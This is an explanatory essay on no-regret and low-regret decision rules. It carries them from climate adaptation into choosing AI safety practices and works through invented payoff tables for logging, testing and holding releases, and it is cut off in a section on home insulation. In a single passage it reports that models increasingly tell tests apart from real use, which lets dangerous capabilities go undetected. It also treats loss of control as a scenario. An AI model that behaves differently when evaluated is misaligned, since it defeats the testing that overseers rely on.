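# No-regret and low-regret criteria for adopting AI safety practices

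## What no-regret and low-regret mean, and why AI developers face the question

No-regret and low-regret measures are ones that planners can defend without first agreeing on what will happen. A no-regret measure leaves society better off than doing nothing in every future considered, after counting all costs. A low-regret measure leaves society slightly worse off in futures where it proves unneeded and much better off in others. Both terms come from climate policy, where governments have to choose flood defences, crops and power stations decades before anyone can check the forecasts.

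AI developers now face a similar choice. Suppose engineers at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, propose to log every time a model does something dangerous. The proposal looks sensible, but it would take staff time and create records that plaintiffs could use against the company in court, and nobody has shown that such logs make AI safer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, several jurisdictions have set up transparency and incident-reporting frameworks, but these are too recent for anyone to be sure how useful they are. The company can't settle the matter by asking how big the danger is either, because experts disagree about that too.

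### Deep uncertainty

Planners call this condition deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. The definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which 195 governments commission assessments of climate science, also includes disagreement over how to weigh outcomes against each other. A motor insurer faces much milder uncertainty. She cannot predict which drivers will crash, but she knows roughly how many will, so she can set a premium.

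*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) gives a climate example. Scientists can project the rise in global mean temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in a single river basin, but an official deciding how high to build a levee needs the rainfall projection.

The comparable question for AI is whether AI systems will soon speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with proven skill at prediction) gave 8%. The mechanism is also disputed, which makes planning harder than a disagreement about probabilities alone would. If every advance that speeds up research also makes the next advance easier, decades of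 progress could fit into years. If researchers still have to wait for large experiments to find out whether an idea worked, the acceleration may fade. Even two people who agreed on the mechanism and the odds could differ over how long they would delay a useful medical tool to make a catastrophe less likely.

Advisers traditionally settle on a best forecast and then pick the policy that does best under it. Critics call this "predict-then-act" and object that it rewards overconfidence, since scientists who want a recommendation adopted have a reason to play down their doubts. These critics prefer to look for actions that people can agree on while still disagreeing about the facts. A no-regret measure fits this aim best, because an engineer who expects disaster and a colleague who thinks the subject is overblown could both support it.

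### From energy savings to flood defences

The term "no-regret" began in climate planning, where it described some forms of mitigation, or cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Some cuts save money. Better insulation lowers heating bills whether or not the climate changes, so a government that doubts climate forecasts still has a reason to support it. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2020), a web copy of the glossary from the panel's 2007 report on mitigation, defines a no-regret policy as one that would "generate net social benefits whether or not there is climate change" from human emissions. Under the same entry, a single option qualifies if *B* ≥ *C*, where *B* is the total of all benefits except avoided climate change, such as lower energy costs and cleaner local air, and *C* is the total of all costs to society.

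The size of *B* depends on the discount rate, because economists value later savings less than immediate ones. If insulating a house costs £1,000 and saves £150 a year for ten years, the savings are worth about £1,158 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, so the insulation pays for itself. At 10% they are worth about £922, and it does not. A household that has to borrow at 10% and a government that discounts at 5% will therefore disagree over whether the insulation is no-regret, though neither is mistaken. The IPCC's phrase "costs to society" implies using the government's rate.

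Bengio and colleagues point out that many AI-related harms fall on people outside the company developing the AI, and that legal liability for these harms remains unclear. A safety practice could therefore lose a developer money but benefit society as a whole, and it would still be no-regret by the IPCC's test.

The idea then moved to adaptation, which means adjusting to a changing climate. *Early VfM Adaptation Toolkit* (Watkiss, Hunt and Savage, 2014), a value-for-money guide for the UK's Department for International Development, quotes the IPCC's definition for this field, which covers measures that bring a net gain to society, the economy or both, whether or not human activity changes the climate. The definition barely changed, but the calculations became harder. Mitigation planners can rank any two options by the cost of each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while adaptation planners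 have no such common measure, and a measure that works in one place may fail in another.

Planners avoided part of this difficulty by starting with the damage that weather already causes, which they call the adaptation deficit. In Nepal, floods and other water disasters cost the equivalent of 1.5% of national output in an average year. A measure that reduces this loss brings benefits even while people still disagree about the future climate. Watkiss and colleagues concede that many of the favourite examples, such as wasting less of the harvest, are really development projects. A planner can therefore call a measure no-regret because it was worth doing anyway, even if it does little about the threat in question.

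AI safety also lacks a common unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon, and it has its own deficit in protection against current harms. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and state-associated groups use it in cyberattacks. A practice that reduces those harms is more likely to be worth adopting however AI develops. A practice that guards only against dangers nobody has yet seen needs other benefits to justify it.

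### Four meanings of low-regret

Few measures are worthwhile in every future, so planners needed a weaker label, "low-regret", but they never agreed on what it meant. Watkiss and colleagues collect four definitions in Box 5 of the toolkit. The names in bold are only for reference.

- **Hidden costs.** The measure is no-regret in nature but carries opportunity, policy or transaction costs. Some farming methods suited to a changing climate pay for themselves on paper, for example, but take land out of use.
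- **Worth it now.** The measure is probably worth doing in the present climate and will also help in a changed one. The definition takes in cheap measures whose benefits are hard to price, such as training or better weather information, and cheap measures that teach planners something before a later decision.
- **Cheap insurance.** The measure costs little and brings large benefits if climate change emerges, though perhaps none before then. It may do well in most futures and badly in a few.
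- **Robust or flexible.** The measure performs tolerably across many futures, where a rival might do best in the expected one and poorly in the rest. Or planners can alter it as they learn.

These are different tests, and a measure can pass some and fail others. Repairing leaking water pipes is a good case to try them on, because it saves water immediately and helps in a drought. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish Government, gives leak repair as an example without specifying which of the three labels in its title applies.

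A hypothetical example shows why one might hesitate. A water company can repair its worst pipes for £7 million, but digging up the streets costs drivers and shopkeepers another £3 million. The water saved is worth £8 million if the climate stays as it is and £23 million if droughts become common. If only the company's costs are counted, the repairs gain £1 million in the unchanged climate. If all costs are counted, they lose £2 million in the unchanged climate and gain £13 million if droughts become common.

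| Test | Verdict on the repairs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret, company's books | Pass | Gains in both climates |
| No-regret, all costs | Fail | Loses £2 million if the climate stays as it is |
| Hidden costs | Pass | Pays on paper; the street works are the hidden cost |
| Worth it now | Fail | Loses today, unless some unpriced benefit exceeds £2 million |
| Cheap insurance | Unclear | Depends on whether £10 million counts as a low cost |
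| Robust or flexible | Pass on flexibility | The company can go street by street and stop |

Two consultants who agree on every figure in this example could, in good faith, give the same water company opposite reports because they use different definitions. The verdict also depends on how many leaks the company fixes. The worst leaks are cheap to fix for the water they save and the last few are very expensive, so "fix the leaks" covers a range of measures, only some of which pass. Watkiss and colleagues make the same point about the adaptation deficit in general, arguing that it makes sense to shrink it only until the next improvement costs as much as it saves.

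Policy papers are seldom this careful. *Ways of framing adaptation*, a guide from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), treats "no-regret, low-regret or robust" as one family of options favoured in policy documents. ClimateXChange, by contrast, requires that a no-regret action not involve hard trade-offs with other policy goals, a condition missing from the IPCC's wording.

From here on, a low-regret measure is one that loses little compared with doing nothing in futures where it proves unnecessary, and gains a lot in others. This is closest to cheap insurance, except that it concerns the net loss rather than the price. The pipe repairs qualify if £2 million is small compared with £13 million. No definition can settle how small is small enough, but five questions make most disagreements explicit. What is the measure being compared with? In which futures does it lose, and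 how much? What is its full cost? What side effects does it have? Can it be undone, and what else could the same effort have achieved?

In decision theory, "regret" means the gap, in a given future, between the result of the option chosen and the result of the best option available. Formal methods built on such comparisons include minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest gap is smallest, and robust decision-making, which tests options against many simulated futures. Even a no-regret policy can leave plenty of regret in this sense, because it only has to beat inaction, and some other policy may have done far better. Computer scientists use "no-regret learning" differently, to describe algorithms that choose repeatedly and whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero.

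### Win-win measures, and why nobody has taken them already

A win-win measure serves another goal besides its original one. Mending leaky pipes reduces the risk of drought and also saves the electricity used to pump the lost water, which cuts emissions. The term has no formal definition, and people often use it as if it meant no-regret. But a measure can serve several goals without being worthwhile in every future, as no-regret requires. In the invented example, the repairs serve two goals but lose money if the climate does not change.

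Economists tend to be suspicious of these labels, because if a measure pays for itself whatever happens, somebody should have taken it already. Watkiss and colleagues give several reasons why nobody may have. Sometimes the benefits fall outside any market, so an investor can earn more elsewhere. Sometimes people lack finance or information, distrust new techniques, or find the measure too much trouble to organise. A government can remove some of these obstacles. But land that a farmer has to give up is a real cost, and a measure was wrongly labelled no-regret if the analyst left that cost out.

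For AI, the benign explanations are strong. Competition pushes developers to release products quickly and do less work on risk, and a company has little reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on others. So if a developer has not adopted a practice, that is weak evidence against it, but still some evidence, because developers know their own costs better than outside advocates do.

### Precaution, and waiting for evidence

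People often confuse the no-regret test with the precautionary principle, which the IPCC takes from Article 3 of the UN climate convention. Under this principle, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone measures because full scientific certainty is lacking, though the measures should be cost-effective.

The precautionary principle treats the threat as the reason to act, whereas the no-regret test requires showing that a measure would be worthwhile even if the threat never materialised. A sea wall that costs £500 million and is useless unless the sea rises fails the no-regret test and is hardly low-regret either, but a government could defend it as a precaution. However, a precautionary argument persuades only people who accept that the threat is serious enough to count, which is exactly what people dispute in AI. The principle also gives little help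 in choosing among measures, since it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

Waiting for better evidence is the other obvious policy, and there are good arguments for it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting makes most sense when evidence accumulates regardless of what anyone decides. A hydrologist who waits ten years gets ten more years of rainfall records. But AI companies hold much of what an outsider would want to know about AI risk, and they have commercial reasons not to share it, so ten years of waiting could produce little evidence. The "worth it now" definition therefore suits AI well, even though the phrase comes from flood planning, because it leaves room for cheap measures that produce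 information. Even someone who doubts the danger could find a good incident log worth keeping, because it might provide evidence for that view.

### Three futures for AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 against which a safety practice could be tested. They come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which considers all four plausible. Progress could stall, leaving systems that do hours of human work quickly but unreliably. It could slow but still produce useful assistants. It could continue until AI systems complete many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, or accelerate until they match or surpass people in cognitive work generally.

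These scenarios describe what AI systems can do. Whether a safety practice is worth adopting depends more on what goes wrong, so evaluating these practices requires a different set of scenarios.

In a *slow progress* scenario, AI spreads gradually and severe harms stay rare, even if the technology keeps improving. Medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely, and other sectors could be just as slow to adopt very capable models. In this scenario, everyday benefits would have to justify most safety practices.

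People could misuse AI systems to cause large-scale harm, or the systems could cause serious accidents by failing in high-stakes settings. An early sign of the misuse risk came in 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. AI agents act with little supervision, which leaves people less time to step in before an error does damage.

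*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues use the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

The three futures have no assigned probabilities, and they can overlap or follow one another. A developer can use them without believing in all of them. The developer only needs to ask what burden each practice would impose, and what losses it would prevent, in each future.

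The exercise could stop there for water pipes, because a mended pipe leaks less in every climate, but an AI practice may not work. For instance, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. A developer that paid for such a test and became less careful because of the result might be worse off than one that never ran it. The difference would be greatest in the loss-of-control future, where the developer most needed the test.

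## The decision rules, worked through with numbers

In this invented example, a frontier developer is about to release a model and has four options. It can do nothing further, keep a log of dangerous incidents, test the model for dangerous abilities before release, or hold the release until someone proves the model safe. To keep the arithmetic short, it can choose only one. The table gives each option's net benefit to society in the three futures, compared with doing nothing. The numbers here and in the variations that follow are also invented.

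| Option | Slow progress | Misuse and accidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a log | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Test before release | −2 | +5 | +20 |
| Hold until proven safe | −30 | −5 | +60 |

The log is a small burden and helps a little in every future. Testing is a net loss if severe harms stay rare, but a net benefit in the other two futures. Holding deprives people of a useful model for a long time, which is a very large loss if the model was harmless. In the loss-of-control future, holding prevents enough damage to still have a net benefit of 60.

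### Six rules and three answers

Let *v*(*a*, *f*) be the net benefit of option *a* in future *f*, and let *V*(*f*) be the highest net benefit that any option on the list achieves in that future. The regret of an option is the difference between the two:

*r*(*a*, *f*) = *V*(*f*) − *v*(*a*, *f*)

In the next table, *n* is the number of futures, and min, max and Σ (the sum) run over the futures.

| Rule | In words | Formula | Result here |
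|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Better than doing nothing in every future | *v*(*a*, *f*) > 0 for every *f* | Log |
| Low-regret | Never loses more than *L*, and gains at least *G* in some future | *v*(*a*, *f*) ≥ −*L* for every *f*, and *v*(*a*, *f*) ≥ *G* for some *f* | Testing, if *L* = 3 and *G* = 10 |
| Best worst case | The least bad result if everything goes wrong | Maximise min *v*(*a*, *f*) | Log |
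| Minimax regret | The smallest largest regret | Minimise max *r*(*a*, *f*) | Holding |
| Equal weights | The best average, with every future counting the same | Maximise (1/*n*) Σ *v*(*a*, *f*) | Holding |
| Satisficing | Good enough in most futures | Maximise the number of futures in which *v*(*a*, *f*) ≥ *t* | Testing, if *t* = 5 |

The no-regret and low-regret tests apply to each measure separately, while the other four rules are for choosing from the list. Only the log passes the no-regret test. (The IPCC's version has ≥ in place of >, so it also admits a measure that breaks even.) Testing fails because it loses 2 in the slow future, but a developer who will accept a loss of up to 3 for a gain of at least 10 in another future can call it low-regret. Holding loses ten times that limit, so it fails both tests. Oddly, the log is safe to adopt but not low-regret by this formula, because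 it never gains more than 4, which is too little to make much difference.

The best-worst-case rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. The log's worst result is +1, against 0 for doing nothing, −2 for testing and −30 for holding, so the log wins. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a softer version that scores each option by adding its best result, weighted by α, to its worst, weighted by 1 − α. The log still wins if α is below about 0.16, testing wins from there to about 0.41, and holding wins above that. People usually read α as a measure of optimism, which is strange here because the "optimist" holds the release in hope of the +60, which comes only if AI systems would otherwise have escaped control.

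Minimax regret avoids comparing one future with another in this way. The statistician Leonard Savage sets out the rule in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), but calls regret "loss" because he found the word "regret" too emotional and thought it implied that people would always find out what they had missed. Subtracting each entry in the first table from the best in its column gives the regrets.

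| Option | Slow progress | Misuse and accidents | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Keep a log | 0 | 3 | 56 | 56 |
| Test before release | 3 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Hold until proven safe | 31 | 10 | 0 | 31 |

The log is the only no-regret measure, but its largest regret is 56, only slightly below the 60 for doing nothing. That regret occurs in the loss-of-control future, where the log gains 4 and the developer could have gained 60. So we can know that a company has adopted every no-regret measure on its list and still know very little about how well protected it is.

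The largest regret can be lower than 31 if the developer is allowed to choose at random, as Savage, following Wald, permitted. If the developer tossed a weighted coin that came up "hold" 54% of the time and "test" otherwise, its largest average regret would fall to about 18. A board would have trouble explaining a product launch decided this way, so the rest of the example leaves out random choices.

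Equal weighting goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who argued that someone with no reason to think one case more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. The averages are 2.3 for the log, 7.7 for testing and 8.3 for holding, so holding wins narrowly.

Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out to describe rational choice by organisms with limited ability to calculate. If good enough means a net benefit of at least 5, testing meets the threshold in two futures, holding in one and the log in none. If it means at least 1, the log meets the threshold in all three, so the rule selects it. The result therefore depends mostly on the threshold, which people can debate more openly than the same judgment hidden in a formula.

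### The worst case depends on where you measure from

The log ranked first under Wald's rule because the table measures every option against doing nothing. But doing nothing is much worse in some futures than in others. Suppose that, with no further safety measures, society ends up at 0 in the slow future, −20 in the misuse future and −100 in the loss-of-control future. Adding each option's net benefits to these baselines gives the following levels.

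| Option | Slow progress | Misuse and accidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −20 | −100 |
| Keep a log | +1 | −18 | −96 |
| Test before release | −2 | −15 | −80 |
| Hold until proven safe | −30 | −25 | −40 |

Now the worst case for every option is loss of control, and holding has the least bad result, −40. The same rule that favored the mildest measure now favors the most drastic one, though the measures' effects have not changed. Anyone who appeals to "the worst case" in an argument about AI should therefore say whether they mean the worst outcome for the world or the worst a measure could do compared with leaving it out.

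Regret does not have this problem, because subtracting one payoff from another cancels the starting level. Savage makes the same point with a coin-guessing game in which the player pays a tax of 10 or collects a bonus of 20, depending on the coin's denomination. The player's guess doesn't change the tax or the bonus, so neither affects the player's regret.

Critics of Wald's rule usually complain that it considers only the worst future, however low the results there are. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that a set of axioms proposed by the mathematician John Milnor in 1954 leads to the rule only if the ranges of possible results in different futures overlap. If every result in one future is worse than every result in the others, a person can ignore that future and still satisfy the axioms. In the table of levels, results under loss of control run from −100 to −40, and no result elsewhere falls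 below −30. Someone who ignored loss of control and applied Wald's rule to the other two futures would choose testing, with a worst result of −15. The axioms alone therefore don't require anyone to consider loss of control, but that is hardly a reason to ignore it, since the options differ most there.

Wald's rule can also lead people to ignore evidence. Savage describes an example by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann in which a person watches a coin land many times, then states a probability of heads for the next toss and pays a fine that grows with the square of the error. To minimise the worst expected fine, the person should always say 50%, even if nearly every toss landed heads. Under minimax regret, the person's answer depends on the tosses. A developer deciding whether to pay for tests would want a rule that lets the results change its decision.

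### Adding an option nobody chooses

Regret has its own weakness, because *V*(*f*) depends on which other options are on the list. If the law or the developer's investors rule out holding, the best results in the three futures are +1, +5 and +20, and the largest regrets become 20 for doing nothing, 16 for the log and 3 for testing. Testing then wins easily, which is unsurprising because holding, the previous winner, is gone.

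The next change is harder to defend. Suppose we restore the holding option and add a fifth, removing an existing safeguard, with net benefits of +60, 0 and −100. The safeguard might block many harmless requests, so removing it would be very convenient if AI turns out to be fairly safe. The best result in the slow future rises from 1 to 60, which adds 59 to every other option's regret there.

| Option | Slow progress | Misuse and accidents | Loss of control | Largest regret |
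|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Keep a log | 59 | 3 | 56 | 59 |
| Test before release | 62 | 0 | 40 | 62 |
| Hold until proven safe | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Remove a safeguard | 0 | 5 | 160 | 160 |

The log now ranks first with 59, and even doing nothing ranks ahead of testing, 60 to 62. Removing the safeguard ranks last by a wide margin, yet adding it to the list has changed the choice from the most cautious option to a far weaker one.

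The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret. Savage illustrates it with a customer at the butcher's who hears that there are geese and therefore takes a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. Savage concedes that this would be absurd if minimax regret were supposed to find the best option, but replies that nobody claims it does. He sees it as a rule of thumb for situations where people cannot work out what is best.

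He has a better reply for groups. A banquet committee that has nearly agreed on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck, and nobody would think the committee irrational. Here the columns stand for people with different opinions instead of different futures, and an option's regret is each person's complaint against it. A developer's managers are often in this position. If some of them expect slow progress and learn that an existing safeguard is costing 60, their complaint against any further delay grows.

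The reply works less well if people can choose what to put on the list. An employee who dislikes testing could make it lose by proposing a reckless option that would do very well in the slow future, even without expecting anyone to accept it. To guard against this, the developer can calculate the regrets with and without the options that no one involved would adopt. If the two calculations favor different options, the developer should discuss the reckless one directly. In this case it would learn that its existing safeguard may be badly designed, which is useful but doesn't affect whether testing is better than a log.

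The menu does not affect Wald's rule or equal weights in this way. Nor does it affect the no-regret and low-regret tests, which compare each measure only with doing nothing and so cannot show whether another measure would be better. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and notes that none of the common rules has them all. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock gives examples to show that the conditions are necessary.

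### Who chooses the futures?

Every rule so far takes the three futures as given, and a different set can produce a different winner. The equal-weights rule is the most sensitive to this choice. Suppose an analyst splits the slow future into one where the technology stalls and one where it improves but spreads slowly, and each option scores the same in both. Each of the four futures now gets a quarter of the weight, so holding falls to an average of −1.25 and testing wins with 5.25. The result changes even though the analyst has learned nothing new about AI.

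Duplicate columns don't affect Wald's rule or minimax regret, but both are very sensitive to new extremes. For example, the managers might add a future in which the model would quickly have led to life-saving drugs, so that holding loses 80, testing loses 2, and the log makes no difference. Holding's largest regret would then rise from 31 to 80, and the minimax regret choice would switch to testing, whose largest regret is 40. Removing a future can matter as much. If the managers drop loss of control as science fiction, the log and testing tie with a largest regret of 3, and holding loses in every future that remains.

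No-regret is also a fragile criterion, because a single future can disqualify an option. In one such future, criminals steal the incident log and use it as a guide to attacking the model. If the resulting losses exceed what the log saves, no option on the list is no-regret any longer. An imaginative opponent can nearly always find a future like this, which a supporter can nearly always leave out of the analysis.

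Savage describes a paper-napkin manufacturer who wants to know how much to spend on checking quality but has no idea how customers will respond to better or worse napkins. If he considers every possible public reaction and applies minimax regret rigorously, he will go out of business. Savage thought that in practice the manufacturer would, and should, use his own judgment about the public and use the formal rule only for the state of the napkins.

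The same division of labour seems reasonable for AI. People who use these rules can agree to include any future that one of them takes seriously, and to say which future determines the result. They still have to use judgment, because someone has to decide which futures to consider.

### Leaving out the odds

The rules also ignore how likely each future is. Under minimax regret, the developer should hold the release whether the chance of losing control is one in three or one in a million. Savage's own example is an even bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, someone offered the bet should toss a fair coin to decide whether to take it, though in the 1950s any sensible person would have bet against it.

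A rule designed only to protect against one case can also give up a lot in others. Savage reports an example by Herman Rubin about estimating how often a coin lands heads from 100,000 tosses. If the coin is exactly fair, the minimax estimate is 0.64% better than the obvious one, the share of heads seen. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the obvious estimate is 3.5% better, and its advantage grows as the coin becomes more lopsided. Hardly anyone would choose the minimax estimate unless they were already sure the coin was close to fair.

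The standard reply is that under deep uncertainty nobody knows the odds, or at least nobody has odds that others accept. Savage, who believed that people should act on their personal probabilities, still saw some merit in this. He writes that he might suspect another option had a smaller expected loss but not know his own mind well enough to rely on that suspicion, while being quite sure of the largest loss the minimax option could bring. But he thought this argument was persuasive only if the minimax option's largest regret is small compared with what serious alternatives could lose in believable futures. By that standard, he would have found the case for holding not very persuasive, since its largest regret is 31 against 40 for testing. The case for testing when holding is unavailable is much better, at 3 against 16.

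Savage also argues that a decision rule implicitly assigns probabilities when it ranks options consistently, whatever other options are available, and never prefers an option that does worse in some futures and better in none. By the 1972 edition of his book, he had come to count minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

A compromise is to work backwards and ask what odds would justify each choice. Let *p* be the probability of loss of control and split the rest evenly between the other two futures. Holding beats testing on average if

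60*p* − 17.5(1 − *p*) > 20*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above 32%. If the remaining probability all belongs to the slow future, the threshold rises to 41%, and if it all belongs to misuse, it falls to 20%. The managers don't have to agree on a forecast to use these figures. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 15% disagree by a factor of three, but both should prefer testing to holding, provided they accept the numbers in the table. Equal weights favoured holding only because one in three happens to be just above 32%.

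### Small losses add up

Suppose the developer adopts ten measures, each of which loses 2 in the slow future, within the limit of 3. If the losses add, the package loses 20, nearly seven times the limit. A company or regulator that checks measures one at a time can therefore create a heavy burden without deciding to.

The benefits may not add at all. Suppose each of the ten measures costs 2 and prevents 22 of damage in the loss-of-control future, for a gain of 20 on its own. If they all prevent the same damage, the package costs 20 and prevents 22, so society gains only 2 in that future and still loses 20 in the slow one. Even no-regret measures can produce a net loss when combined. Suppose two measures each cost 2 and save 3, so that either one alone gains 1. If they save the same 3, adopting both loses 1.

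Measures can also work better together than apart. An incident log and a testing programme might cost less together because they share staff and records, and testers might learn from the log what to look for. In either case, the remedy is to judge each new measure against the ones already in place instead of against doing nothing, and to set a loss limit for the whole package. The tenth duplicate measure then loses 2 in every future, so it fails.

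### Robust decision-making

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision-making. This method addresses some of the objections above by keeping the lists of options and futures open to revision. RAND's Robert Lempert describes its five steps in a chapter of *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research* (Mearns, Forest and colleagues, 2025).

1. The people involved agree on what they want to achieve, what they could do, what they are unsure of, and how they think actions lead to results. They usually write the last of these as a computer model.
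2. Analysts run the model on each proposed strategy in a large number of futures, by varying the uncertain quantities, and store the results.
3. Statistical software searches the results for what the failures have in common. The answer is a short description of the conditions under which a strategy misses its goals.
4. Decision-makers compare strategies under those conditions. They can ask, for instance, how likely the conditions would have to be before one strategy became a better choice than another.
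5. They look for new strategies that fail less often or less badly, and test those in turn.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a short guide to the method, describes a process that repeats until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy, one that performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts often compare strategies by regret, but they look for a tolerable level rather than the minimum. Mearns and colleagues warn that the many measures of robustness can rank strategies differently, and that none is best in all circumstances. The people involved therefore often choose the measure in the first step, along with their goals.

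Testing in the invented example shows what the search for failures might find. The +20 in the loss-of-control future assumes that the tests always work. Suppose instead that they catch a share *q* of the dangers, and that misses do harm because staff who trust the tests become careless. Let the net benefit be

22*q* − 10(1 − *q*) − 2

where 22 is the damage prevented if the tests catch everything, 10 is the harm from false reassurance if they catch nothing, and 2 is the cost of testing. With *q* = 1 this gives the original +20. Testing breaks even at *q* = 0.375, and below about 0.28 it loses more than 3 and is no longer low-regret. An analyst who varied the 10 and the 2 as well, over thousands of runs, might report that testing fails mainly where tests miss most dangers and staff rely on them heavily. The developer could respond by measuring how often its tests miss known dangers, or by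 keeping its other precautions in place when a model passes.

An early use of the method compared four climate policies: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. Economists disagreed about the subsidies, partly because standard models poorly represented things that affected the subsidies' value, such as differences in how buyers behave. The tax and subsidies together proved robust by two measures, the range of conditions in which they did well and minimax regret.

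A later study of the Colorado River used computers to find the best set of water projects for each of many futures. The analysts put the projects that appeared in most of those sets at the start of the plan and kept the others for futures in which they would be needed. This test for low-regret first steps is stricter than asking whether each project beats doing nothing, because a project must also be chosen over the alternatives.

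When the method is applied to AI, its weak point is the model in the first step. A hydrologist can simulate a river with some confidence, but nobody has a validated model of how a testing programme affects the chance of losing control of an AI system. Lempert's answer is that the method suits cases where no single model can be validated, because analysts use the runs to map assumptions to consequences rather than to predict. This is fair, but it limits what the results mean. The figure of 0.375 in the example above follows entirely from three invented numbers. The developer can learn from it that the miss rate matters and roughly which values are worrying, but somebody still has to measure the miss rate.

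### Plans with trigger points

Many of the new strategies from the fifth step are adaptive plans, which change over time. An adaptive plan has a first action, something to monitor, and a further action that planners agree in advance to take if the monitored quantity crosses a set level, called the trigger point. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a method built around such plans, has many users in flood management. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* lists regional flood managers in New Zealand and the Dutch national government among them. Planners have to set the trigger early enough to leave time for the next action. If a barrier takes fifteen years to build, for example, the trigger point has to be reached at least fifteen years before the barrier is needed.

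The developer could adopt such a plan by testing now and holding the release only if the test results cross an agreed danger level. If this works as intended, the results never reach that level in the slow and misuse futures, and the plan scores the same as testing, −2 and +5. In the loss-of-control future, the developer holds somewhat late and gains 50 instead of 60. The plan's regrets are therefore 3, 0 and 10, and the largest is far below the 31 for holding from the start.

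All of the improvement depends on the trigger. If it trips by mistake in the slow future, the developer both runs the tests and holds, for a loss of 32 and a regret of 33. If it fails to trip in the loss-of-control future, the plan is no better than testing alone and the regret is 40. Both regrets are higher than the 31 that the plan was meant to improve on. The developer therefore needs some evidence about how often the tests raise false alarms and how often they miss real danger before it gives up the option of holding from the start.

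### The five questions

None of the rules is enough by itself to decide whether to adopt a practice, but each reveals something that a label such as "low-regret" can hide. The five questions make these things explicit, and the invented example shows how.

1. Compared with what? If the developer already keeps a log and would have to drop it to free staff for testing, the right comparison is with the log, and testing is worth −3, +3 and +16 instead of −2, +5 and +20.
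2. In which futures does it lose, and how much? "Holding may be costly" is too vague to argue with. A loss of 30 if progress is slow and 5 if misuse is the main problem is something another person can dispute.
3. What does it cost in full? Compliance cost covers money, staff time, delay and legal exposure, and outsiders may bear costs as well. If lawsuits over the log cost 1.5 more than expected in the slow future, its +1 becomes −0.5 and it is no longer no-regret.
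4. What side effects has it? False reassurance from tests is one, and it never appears in the testing budget.
5. Can it be undone, and what else could the effort have bought? A hold that lapses after three months risks much less than one that lasts until somebody produces a proof. And if the engineers who run the tests could have prevented more harm by protecting the model from theft, then testing was the wrong use of their time even in the futures where it beats doing nothing.

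## How no-regret measures turned out in climate policy

Climate planners have used the no-regret label for more than thirty years, and researchers have checked some of the measures they applied it to. The best evidence is on home insulation, which cost about twice what it saved in a large US experiment. Efficient irrigation helps the farmer but often leaves no more water in the river. Early warnings of storms and floods probably deserve the label, although the published ratios of benefits to costs rest on rough assumptions.

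### Home insulation

The case for insulation rests on engineering estimates. An auditor measures a house, and a computer model calculates how much heat it would lose with and without better insulation. The difference, priced at current fuel rates, is the estimated saving. By this estimate, many improvements pay for themselves through lower bills, even without counting the benefit to the climate. Yet most households don't make them, which economists call the energy efficiency gap.

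Some economists doubt that the gap is as large as it looks. Their best-known objection is that the engineers leave out hidden costs, such as finding a builder, clearing the attic, taking a day off work and living with the dust. A simpler possibility is that the engineers overestimate the savings.

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested the savings from the US Weatherization Assistance Program, which has improved the homes of more than 7 million low-income families for free since 1976. The programme pays only for improvements that its audit software predicts will save at least a dollar for every dollar spent.

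The researchers could not turn eligible families away from a federal programme, so they randomised the encouragement to apply. Simply comparing insulated homes with uninsulated ones could have been misleading, because families who apply may differ from those who don't. For example, a family might apply because a new baby will keep someone at home all winter, and its heating bill would then rise for reasons unrelated to the insulation. From about 34,000 Michigan households that seemed eligible, the researchers chose a quarter at random and hired a canvassing firm to recruit them. The canvassers made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, helped people assemble their documents, and sometimes drove them to the programme's offices. The other households could still apply, but got no help.

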